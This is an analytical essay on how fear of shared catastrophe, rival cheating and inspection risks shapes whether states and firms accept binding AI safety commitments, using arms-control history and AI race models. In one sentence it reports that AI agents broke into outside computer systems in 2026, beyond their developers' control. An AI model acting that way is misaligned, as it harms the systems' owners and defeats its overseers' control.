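# How threat perceptions change states' and firms' acceptance of binding AI safety commitments

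## Binding commitments, threat perception and the decision to accept

A binding AI safety commitment is an obligation, set out in a treaty or law, that applies to those who develop or use artificial intelligence and has legal consequences if breached. Governments and companies often oppose such commitments, and some later accept one. A common explanation is that they have come to fear something more, such as an accident with the technology or a competitor's lead. In arms control, however, fear has led states both to join treaties and to leave them. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Governments had reason to feel threatened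 in both cases, but they feared different things and expected different results from a treaty.

### Binding and voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding commitment because it is law. The European Commission can fine companies that breach its rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The arrangement that the United States and China reached in September 2026 is voluntary. By the American account, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. As the security-policy outlet War on the Rocks (2026) pointed out, the arrangement has no enforcement, no verification (a way for parties to check each other's compliance) and no limits on what either country builds. Its value, if it has any, is as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline or an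 incident notice that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European set of confidence-building measures. A treaty is somewhat harder to abandon, although most treaties have a withdrawal clause that lets a state leave legally.

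A treaty can also be legally binding without providing for much verification beyond the parties' own reports. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states, and found that some provide for extensive monitoring while others rely on self-reporting. Her count includes political agreements as well as full treaties, so the number of binding ones is smaller.

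### The steps of acceptance

Acceptance here means moving from opposition towards endorsement, signature, ratification and compliance. A government or company that endorses a rule has only declared support for it. A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, and international law then obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that ratifies the treaty consents to be bound by its obligations, which in many countries requires a vote of the legislature. It complies by meeting those obligations. A late joiner is a state that rejected or criticised a treaty and later became a party to it.

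A party can take one step without the next, or skip one. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the Senate voted it down in 1999, yet the country carried out no nuclear test explosions in the next 25 years. By contrast, Germany and Japan accepted limits on their arms between the world wars and then cheated on them, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts. Saying only that a state "joined" can hide either situation.

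For companies, which do not ratify treaties, acceptance means moving from lobbying against a rule to endorsing it. Once a legislature has passed the rule, companies have to comply whether or not they endorsed it, so a company's compliance is weak evidence that it wanted the law.

### Threat perception and the security dilemma

Threat perception is a decision maker's belief about how likely and how large a harm is, and about who or what would cause it. In international relations, the harm is usually an attack or coercion by another state, and scholars divide the belief into estimates of that state's capabilities and intentions. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) named four components of threat: power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. He studied the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and concluded that states ally against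 the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. In the early Cold War, for example, Western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, even though the United States produced roughly 40% of world output in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5%.

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, defined misperception broadly to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react, and noted that both overestimating and underestimating hostility have led to war. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, had argued that decision makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous, and that they err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too readily. Churchill interpreted each Nazi move through his existing hypothesis just as Chamberlain did, although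 Churchill's hypothesis was more accurate. If Jervis was right, a single alarming report will seldom turn an opponent of regulation into a supporter.

In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) found, using experiments in the United States and China among other evidence, that feeling their own state was powerful made people perceive more threat, because they relied more on gut feeling and prior belief. If this result carries over to AI, the leading powers, whose consent matters most to any agreement, may also be quick to feel threatened.

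Even accurate perception would not guarantee agreement. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Because no higher authority enforces states' promises, each state has to consider what happens if it restrains itself and the other does not.

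Jervis analysed the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so neither has a reason to cooperate in a single round, though repeated play can change this. In both games, cooperation becomes more likely when it brings greater rewards and its breakdown does more harm, when exploiting the other side brings less gain and being exploited does less harm, and when each side is more confident that the other will cooperate.

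Jervis gave most weight to the cost of being the victim. The two sides in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed mainly about this cost. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Unlike states, companies are subject to an authority that can hold all their domestic competitors to the same rule. A firm that would lose business by being careful alone may therefore prefer a law to a pledge. The dilemma remains with foreign competitors, which the law does not reach.

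### The fears involved

People who say that "fear" will or will not produce binding rules on AI may have quite different fears in mind.

- Shared danger is a harm from the technology itself that would fall on all parties, whoever caused it. It gives a party a reason to accept limits, provided that the party thinks the limits would work.
- Rival threat is the harm a party expects if a competitor gains an advantage over it. Usually this makes restraint look dangerous, but it can favour an agreement that would hold the competitor back as well.
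- Fear of spread concerns further states or private groups acquiring the technology. It can unite rivals who already possess it.
- Fear of exclusion or coercion concerns what happens to a party that stays outside, for instance the loss of a market or pressure from a stronger state.

Walt's components describe threats from rivals well but shared dangers badly, because an accident has no intentions and its effects may not depend much on geography. A government can have long experience judging adversaries and still not know how to judge the chance of a technical failure.

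### A simple decision rule

The following inequality is an illustration of how these fears combine. It is not a model that anyone has fitted to data, and no government decides in this way. A party accepts an agreement if

(p0 − p1) × D > G + q × L

Here p0 and p1 are the chances of a catastrophe that the party perceives without and with the agreement, and D is the harm the catastrophe would cause. G is the gain the party forgoes by restraining itself, q is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, and L is the loss if it does. The left side is the expected harm the agreement averts, and the right side is the expected loss from joining.

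Suppose a party puts p0 at 10% and p1 at 4%, with D = 100, G = 3, q = 20% and L = 10. The agreement averts an expected harm of 0.06 × 100 = 6 and imposes an expected loss of 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5, so the party accepts. If it then concludes that a cheating rival could hurt it twice as badly, L rises to 20 and the expected loss to 7, so the party refuses, although it fears the catastrophe as much as before. If better inspection then halves q to 10%, the expected loss falls back to 5 and the party accepts again.

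| Situation | Harm averted | Price of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 20%, L = 10 | 6 | 5 | accept |
| q = 20%, L = 20 | 6 | 7 | refuse |
| q = 10%, L = 20 | 6 | 5 | accept |

With these numbers, the party tolerates up to a 30% chance of undetected cheating when L is 10, but only 15% when L is 20. It therefore needs better inspection when it would lose more from a cheat.

The left side contains a difference, so a party that greatly fears a technology can still refuse an agreement that it expects to reduce the risk only slightly. A party that puts p0 at 30% is three times as worried as the one in the example. But if it thinks the agreement would only lower the chance to 27%, the harm averted is 3, and it refuses in all three situations in the table.

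Changing a treaty's text can also lead a party to accept it without any change in the party's fear. In the earlier refusal, q = 20% and L = 20. If negotiators remove a burdensome clause and those values stay the same, G falls from 3 to 0.5. The treaty also protects less well, so p1 rises from 4% to 5%. The harm averted is then 5 and the burden is 4.5, so the party accepts.

The other fears also affect G or p1. If outsiders face sanctions or lose a market, the gain from staying out, G, is smaller. If the agreement keeps a dangerous technology from spreading, p1 is lower.

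In real cases, one event can change several variables at once. A demonstration of a powerful new AI system may raise both p0 and L, because it makes both the technology and a rival who has it look more dangerous. Whether acceptance then becomes more likely depends on which rises more. The rule also leaves out bargaining. Jervis observed that when a breakdown is the worst outcome for both sides, each has an incentive to convince the other that it will stand firm, and the side that expects the other to stand firm has to give way. A party that openly fears the catastrophe may therefore get a worse deal.

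### Testing whether fear caused a change

When a government changes its position after a frightening event, it is hard to establish that fear caused the change. Jervis faced a similar problem in studying misperception and war. Leaders had plainly been wrong before both world wars, but he thought no one could conclusively answer hypothetical questions such as whether correcting their errors would have kept the peace. Evidence can still make one explanation more likely than another.

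Timing is the first test of whether fear changed a position. The fear has to rise before the position changes, and the inference is stronger if no election or change of leader falls in between. A long delay does not rule fear out, because people revise their beliefs slowly, but it leaves room for other causes. The decision can also come before the fear. Jervis noted that people sometimes develop perceptions to match actions they have already taken. A company that has decided for commercial reasons to support a law may similarly come to talk sincerely about the danger.

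Private records are better evidence than speeches because speakers usually want to influence their audience. Even gloomy statements may mislead. The British foreign secretary and the German chancellor both made well-known dark predictions before the First World War, but Jervis thought it unclear whether these were their considered judgments. Vaynman used interviews with two of Reagan's senior officials and a Soviet document from December 1986 to reconstruct the background to the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. These sources show that American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and that advisers in Moscow studied Reagan's weakened position at home.

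Her explanation is a serious alternative to fear. A state that is sure its adversary will cheat will not sign an agreement. Political upheaval on the other side makes it less sure, and an agreement with intrusive monitoring then becomes a risk worth taking, even though nobody has become more afraid of the weapons. In the inequality, q has fallen and p0 has not changed. This kind of check is difficult to do on AI companies, because their internal deliberations seldom become public except through lawsuits and leaks.

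Where records are missing, comparing similar parties helps. If a shared danger changed one government's position, it should also have changed the positions of others with the same exposure and information, unless something identifiable held them back. Testing this requires studying the parties that did not change, which researchers tend to neglect. Jervis complained that his colleagues studied conflicts far more than peaceful relationships. Researchers also need to be careful about which parties they treat as similar. Britain and France both faced Germany between the wars, but France consistently saw it as a greater threat than Britain did.

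The last check is to compare the text a party accepted with the one it had opposed. If the clause it objected to is gone, the concession probably explains its acceptance better than any new fear does. If the text is unchanged or stricter, fear becomes a more likely explanation, though still not the only one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements that states seek for disarmament, for stability and for advantage over an opponent, and warns against treating negotiations as proof of a cooperative spirit. Between the wars, the United States and Britain accepted naval limits that held Japan to six-tenths of their strength, which was an attractive bargain for them whether or not they saw battleships as a threat. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles served all three purposes over its lifetime, so explaining it by a single fear would leave out some of the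 people who made it possible.

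## Fear of the technology itself

A shared danger can make rivals accept limits, since each would suffer from the other's accident as well as its own. Those who hope for an AI treaty often cite the nuclear test ban of 1963, which followed the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis. Skeptics can cite a recent mathematical argument that a catastrophe, however large, has no effect on competitors' choices in a race if it would hit all of them.

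### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes this estimate as a sign of how strongly leaders then believed in the danger. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen published the remark in 1965, after Kennedy's death, so it is unlikely to have been meant to win support for a treaty.

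The quickest result was the hotline. During the crisis, Washington took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev, and Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his final acceptance because the diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct teletype link, a confidence-building measure that addressed these delays. It began operating at the end of August.

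The test ban grew out of an older fear of radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died. Researchers in St. Louis later collected children's baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Public alarm helped bring the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union into negotiations in 1958, and all three stopped testing for a while. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. By then, alarm over fallout had lasted seven years without producing a treaty.

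The main obstacle to a complete test ban was underground testing. Aircraft could collect the debris of an atmospheric explosion from far away, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union. It asked for twenty inspections a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev, who thought that inspectors would be spies, offered two or three. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet colleague that so few would be enough, but Dean denied it. The two sides had also not settled how an inspection would work, and Kennedy could not count on two-thirds of the Senate to accept fewer than seven.

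In July 1963 the negotiators set aside the comprehensive ban. The treaty the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as their debris stays within the testing country's borders. It provides for no inspections, because each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

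The United States and Britain proposed a very similar partial test ban in August 1962, about seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Less than a year later, Khrushchev accepted one. The terms had barely changed and the leaders were the same, so a new fear of war is a plausible reason for his change of mind. Other plausible reasons are that the Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests in December 1962 and that it broke openly with China during the Moscow talks. Kennedy had favoured a partial ban before the crisis, so the crisis can explain why he wanted one urgently, but not why he favoured one. Most likely, fear made both leaders want an agreement soon, and the inspection problem limited them to a partial ban.

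That agreement reduced fallout by curbing atmospheric tests, but it did not make the nuclear war they had feared much less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support. France refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. China also refused, exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Under the decision rule given earlier, the superpowers could accept the treaty without expecting much from it, because they gave up little and cheating would have been hard to hide.

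Finke argues that strong belief in a danger makes governments care less about sovereignty, and cites the inspections that states accepted under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. A comprehensive test ban would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to allow inspections on their own territory. They remained four inspections a year apart even after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Kennedy thought had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

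In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues more broadly that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These examples show that a crisis can come before a new institution, but not how often a crisis leads to one, because the list leaves out crises that produced no institution. Even in the atomic case, the agency did not open until twelve years after the bombings.

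### The cancellation argument

In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds back survives as long as the other side holds back too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, offers no such safety. In Tan's model two parties compete to deploy AGI. The party that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

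- V is the value of AGI that works safely.
- π is the chance that the system is safe when the leader deploys it. It grows with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each party.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. Tan expects it to be close to zero.

The leader's payoff L and the follower's payoff F are

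L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

If the system is unsafe, both parties lose D, because staying out of the race does not protect the follower. A party is indifferent between leading and following when L = F. The term (1 − π)D appears on both sides of that equation and cancels, which leaves a deployment threshold of

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Above this value, each party would rather deploy than let the other do so. D does not appear in it at all. But D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile in itself. That requires L to be above zero, which happens only when V exceeds

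V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A party in that range expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second. A worse catastrophe (a larger D) widens the region because it raises the upper threshold, V_S, without changing the lower one, V_P.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let π = 50%, I = 5 and S = 0.

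| | D = 40 | D = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Value above which a party deploys to avoid coming second | 10 | 10 |
| Value above which deploying is worthwhile in itself | 50 | 90 |
| Leader's payoff when V = 30 | −10 | −30 |
| Follower's payoff when V = 30 | −20 | −40 |

Doubling D lowers the payoffs of both leader and follower by 20, so the leader is still 10 better off than the follower. If holding back were safe, as Tan assumes for a nuclear standoff, a party that held back would get a payoff of about zero. It would then lead only if V exceeded 50, or 90 after D doubled, so fear would deter it.

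Some people expect a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, to make governments more cautious. Tan argues that it would raise their estimate of D, the size of a catastrophe, which has no effect on the deployment threshold. This account seems too narrow, because people may also conclude from an accident that the systems are less safe than they had thought. That would lower π, which does affect the threshold. If π falls from 50% to 25%, the threshold rises from 10 to 20. This slows the race a little, although with D = 40, deploying is now not worthwhile in itself until V reaches 140.

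As real-world support, Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler hypothesis that the two governments did not believe the warnings.

### When a warning speeds up the race

A warning can make the race faster if a party trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Write π_self for the chance that its own system is safe and π_rival for the chance that the rival's is. With S = 0, the advantage of leading becomes

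L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

D is back, and now it favours deployment. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value a party puts on keeping a less careful rival from going first. The deployment threshold falls to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Even a small difference in trust can affect the decision to deploy. If a party puts its own system at 50% and its rival's at 45%, its threshold is 6 when D = 40 and 2 when D = 80. Once D passes 100, the threshold is below zero, so the party would deploy a system worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying one it considers slightly more dangerous. Tan sees this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. They can all believe that they are the most careful developer, although at most one of them can be right.

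### Adding a joint halt

In Tan's model, the follower always faces a rival that has deployed. The model has no outcome in which both parties hold back, so it cannot show whether fear would make such an outcome more attractive. A simple way to add one is to assume that both parties get zero if neither deploys.

At V = 30 and D = 40, a party that broke the halt would get −10, so it would rather keep the halt if it were sure its rival would too. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because Tan defines the region by the leader's negative payoff. Each increase in D that widens the region therefore also widens the range of values in which a halt could hold without penalties. The cancellation applies to parties that expect to be beaten if they wait, but not to parties that can rely on each other to wait.

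A party also does not need to be certain that its rival will keep the halt. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys despite it. Keeping the halt is then worth −q(1 − π)D. With D = 40, deploying immediately is worth −10, so the party keeps the halt as long as q is below 50%. With D = 80 the threshold rises to 75%, so greater fear makes the party more willing to wait. For the party with the saviour's belief, the threshold rises from 45% to 68% when D doubles. One warning shot could therefore speed up a race between parties that expect no agreement and make an agreement easier for parties that think one is achievable.

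Beyond the suicide region, trust is no longer enough to sustain the halt. At V = 70 and D = 40, breaking it brings a gain of 10, so only a penalty above 10 would prevent a breach. If D doubles, breaking it brings a loss of 10 and no penalty is needed. Fear of the technology can thus partly replace enforcement, but a sufficiently valuable prize will outweigh that fear.

Tan comes close to this point when discussing verification. If monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing costs and benefits and put safety first. Near the end of the race, the same information might provoke a final sprint by the party that was behind. Tan therefore also proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. Removing the suicide region entirely would require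 a deposit of 2D, which Tan concedes no company or state could post. The second is to share the prize. With the numbers used here, the follower would need about 44% of it when D = 40 and 47% when D = 80, a large share for a party that expects to win to give up.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start before the race is under way, and their model does include mutual restraint. Each of two countries chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A cautious country facing an accelerating one still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Racing is the best choice whatever the other does if

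(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 30%, the left side is 16. If both countries estimate c at 10, each accelerates whatever the other does. If they estimate it at 25, mutual restraint becomes stable, because a country that broke it would gain 16 and lose 25. Mutual acceleration also remains stable, because a country whose rival accelerates bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so c cancels, just as D does in Tan's model. The two results are therefore compatible, since one applies to a country that expects restraint from its rival and the other to a country that expects none.

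*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the benefit of winning, W, with the harm of a catastrophe, D, and finds that a mutual pause is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D). The chance has to exceed 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but only 10% if it is nine times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, although it does affect how much assurance a party will want. One reader objected that W might be enormous for a leader who expected AI to save him from dying of old age, which would make his threshold high.

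Several other papers reach similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a trust dilemma and argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the winner might not gain decisive superiority. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Much of this agreement follows from letting the players compare a catastrophe with a world in which nobody races, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

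*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a harder objection, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner raised in 2024. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake, and that an agreement would be unstable because either side could so easily break out of it. If he is right, V rises along with D. In the example above, a warning that raised D from 40 to 80 and V from 30 to 100 would turn a breach from a loss of 10 into a gain of 5, and the halt would need a penalty it did not need before.

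*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants advanced one step per round if they developed safely and one and a half if they did not, but unsafe development carried a higher risk of a setback. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's moves and the fear of falling behind. The setback affected only the participant who took the risk, so the experiment does not test the cancellation argument. If anything, the result is more discouraging, because people developed unsafely even when they alone would bear the consequences.

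### What rivals know about each other

In Tan's model, the parties choose only when to deploy. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets states choose how careful to be. Two states compete, and each state's performance in the race is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses. The winner deploys the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its chosen level of safety. A disaster hurts both states equally.

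Here, unlike in Tan's model, a worse disaster never reduces safety and may increase it. A state that chooses its own level of safety can make a disaster less likely if it wins, so the size of the disaster affects its choice. Tan's leader and follower face the same π when they decide and cannot change it. Fear should therefore produce some caution, even without a treaty, while developers can still trade speed for safety, but it may produce none when the only question left is who deploys today.

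Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly study how states' knowledge of capabilities affects safety in a race. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners would not help it, and the leader has room to be careful. But states that see they are nearly level sacrifice safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Public information is safer than private information in most races but more dangerous in highly decisive ones. Races in which states do not know even their own capability are the safest of all, or at least never more dangerous than races with private information.

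Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would have helped in that case, but it hurt in the space race. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were behind but close, and they sped up a neglected programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, and neither involved much danger of a disaster striking both countries, so they are weak evidence about shared risk.

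After a warning shot, meaning an alarming incident with an advanced AI system, a rival government learns both that such systems are dangerous and how far the developer has got. This may make the race less intense if the rival turns out to be well behind. But if the rival is nearly level and expects a small lead to be decisive, learning about the developer's progress may do more harm than learning about the danger does good.

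### Disagreement about the size of the danger

Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model its assumption that both countries see the same risks and benefits. This limitation is serious for AI. According to statements collected in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", which could mean 1% or 20%, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that it is probably non-negligible.

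Such differences can prevent an agreement even when most of the parties are afraid. Suppose two governments both think that a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as winning would be good. By the ratio given earlier, each would keep a mutual pause if it put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. The first government puts it at 10% and the second at 2%. The second would break the pause, and the first, knowing this, has no reason to begin one. Their average estimate of 6% is above the threshold, but each government acts on its own estimate. The second might still accept something less demanding, such as safety tests or incident reports, but it would go further only if the first offered it a payment or threatened it with a penalty.

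The less fearful party has a similar influence when there is no treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. The assumption is debatable, but the mechanism applies to any two rivals who differ in how much they mind disasters.

Governments that fear AI equally may still want different limits if they fear different things. Finke lists human extinction, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the possible motives for an agreement, and notes that the parties would need to agree on the reason for the limits to know when to relax them. His analysis assumes that they would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He bases this partly on a 2023 statement about extinction risk signed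 by leading AI figures from the United States and China. However, that statement reflects the views of scientists and executives, not those of the governments that would have to sign the treaty.

The nuclear test ban was easier in two respects. Scientists could measure strontium-90 in milk and teeth, whereas there is no agreed way to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. The superpowers could also tolerate some French and Chinese tests, which added to the fallout but did not cancel the benefit of their own restraint. In the AI race models, one capable holdout is enough to defeat a halt. Chesterman describes AI as a fast-moving challenge that lacks the scientific consensus that exists on climate change, where governments have still struggled to act. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, which showed that developers can lose control of what they build. But a government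 that had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could accept every fact about these incidents and still put it below 5%.

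## Fear that a rival will cheat, and what inspection can do

Two governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and still refuse a treaty because each expects the other to cheat. A state could prove that it is keeping its word by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere, so *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states spend so much on arms (about $2.7 trillion in 2016) and sign so few agreements to limit them. Its explanation is that inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The paper calls this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

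### How the trade-off works

In the model, states A and B bargain over a disputed issue. In each period, A either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still invest secretly in arms. Each attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once, because B will use its new strength to demand a better settlement. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

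Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A tolerates this, arms too or attacks. B stays closed to avoid giving A information that would help A in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix. B is not trying to hide its arming, because A already expects B to arm.

A deal saves the cost of arming and conflict. This saving, S, is the most that A can offer B as a reward for compliance. B complies if

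δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W_n − W_p) − k

Here δ is the weight that A and B each give to the next period, W_n is what B can expect from a conflict once it has armed, and W_p is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The more tempting it is to cheat, the higher τ has to be, and Coe and Vaynman call this lower bound on openness the transparency requirement.

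The security requirement sets an upper limit on B's openness. Openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. If it improves them too much, A does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned to attack or counter-arm. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out.

In an example with invented numbers, the disputed issue is worth 10 per period and δ is 90%, so its total value is 100. A conflict gives A 65 and B 30 and destroys the remaining 5, so S is 5. If B has armed first, a conflict gives it 80. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 2 and succeeds 10% of the time. The right side of the inequality is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 2.5, and A has to detect at least 51% of failed attempts.

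This example assumes that A detects 20% of attempts without B's help, and that inspections shift part of the value of a conflict from B to A. We can find the upper bound by adding what each side could get by breaking the deal. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, and A could attack while B is still open. With these numbers, the two amounts exceed the total value once inspection has raised A's prospects in a conflict from 65 to more than about 67.

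| Shift to A per 10 points of extra detection | Detection A needs | Most detection B can safely allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | no limit | yes |
| 0.5 | 54% | 64% | yes |
| 1 | 59% | 42% | no |

In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to reassure A that B isn't cheating would also make it worthwhile for A to attack. B can't safely allow such an inspection, so the states make no deal, although neither is more hostile than in the first row.

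Without the trade-off, the model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would see B begin to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by trying one. In the decision rule given earlier, better inspection only lowered q, the chance that a rival cheats undetected. The trade-off adds a drawback that can grow as q falls.

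The lower bound depends mainly on how much a cheat could gain and how easily it could hide. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when each side already has one hundred. The upper bound depends on what other secrets lie near what inspectors need to see. Plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are few and large. Turning that material into a weapon could happen at many military bases and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need to enter places full of unrelated secrets. In the appendix, which extends the model to two states that can both arm, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

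Coe and Vaynman do not include a shared danger, but the example can easily be extended to cover one. If the technology is dangerous enough to lower what each side can expect from a conflict by 2.5, whether or not B has armed, S doubles to 10. The detection A needs then falls from 51% to 20%, which its own intelligence already provides. Fear of a rival has the opposite effect. If arming first would give B 84 in a conflict instead of 80, A needs to detect 60%. An alarming demonstration of a new technology could increase both the sense of shared danger and the fear of a rival.

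### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq suspended the programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had good reason to distrust its own intelligence. It had misjudged the nuclear programme before the war, and it learned about most of the biological programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, so only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States.

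Such inspections threatened Saddam's life as well as his weapons. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. He lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

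Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own safety. Jervis described this kind of mistake, in which people fit ambiguous information into what they already believe.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and the war would have been avoided. The claim about inspections is well supported, but the claim about the war is less certain, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might not have stopped once it knew he had disarmed.

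### Navies and armies between the wars

The great powers agreed to limit large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they never agreed to limit armies or air forces. The naval treaties needed no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little.

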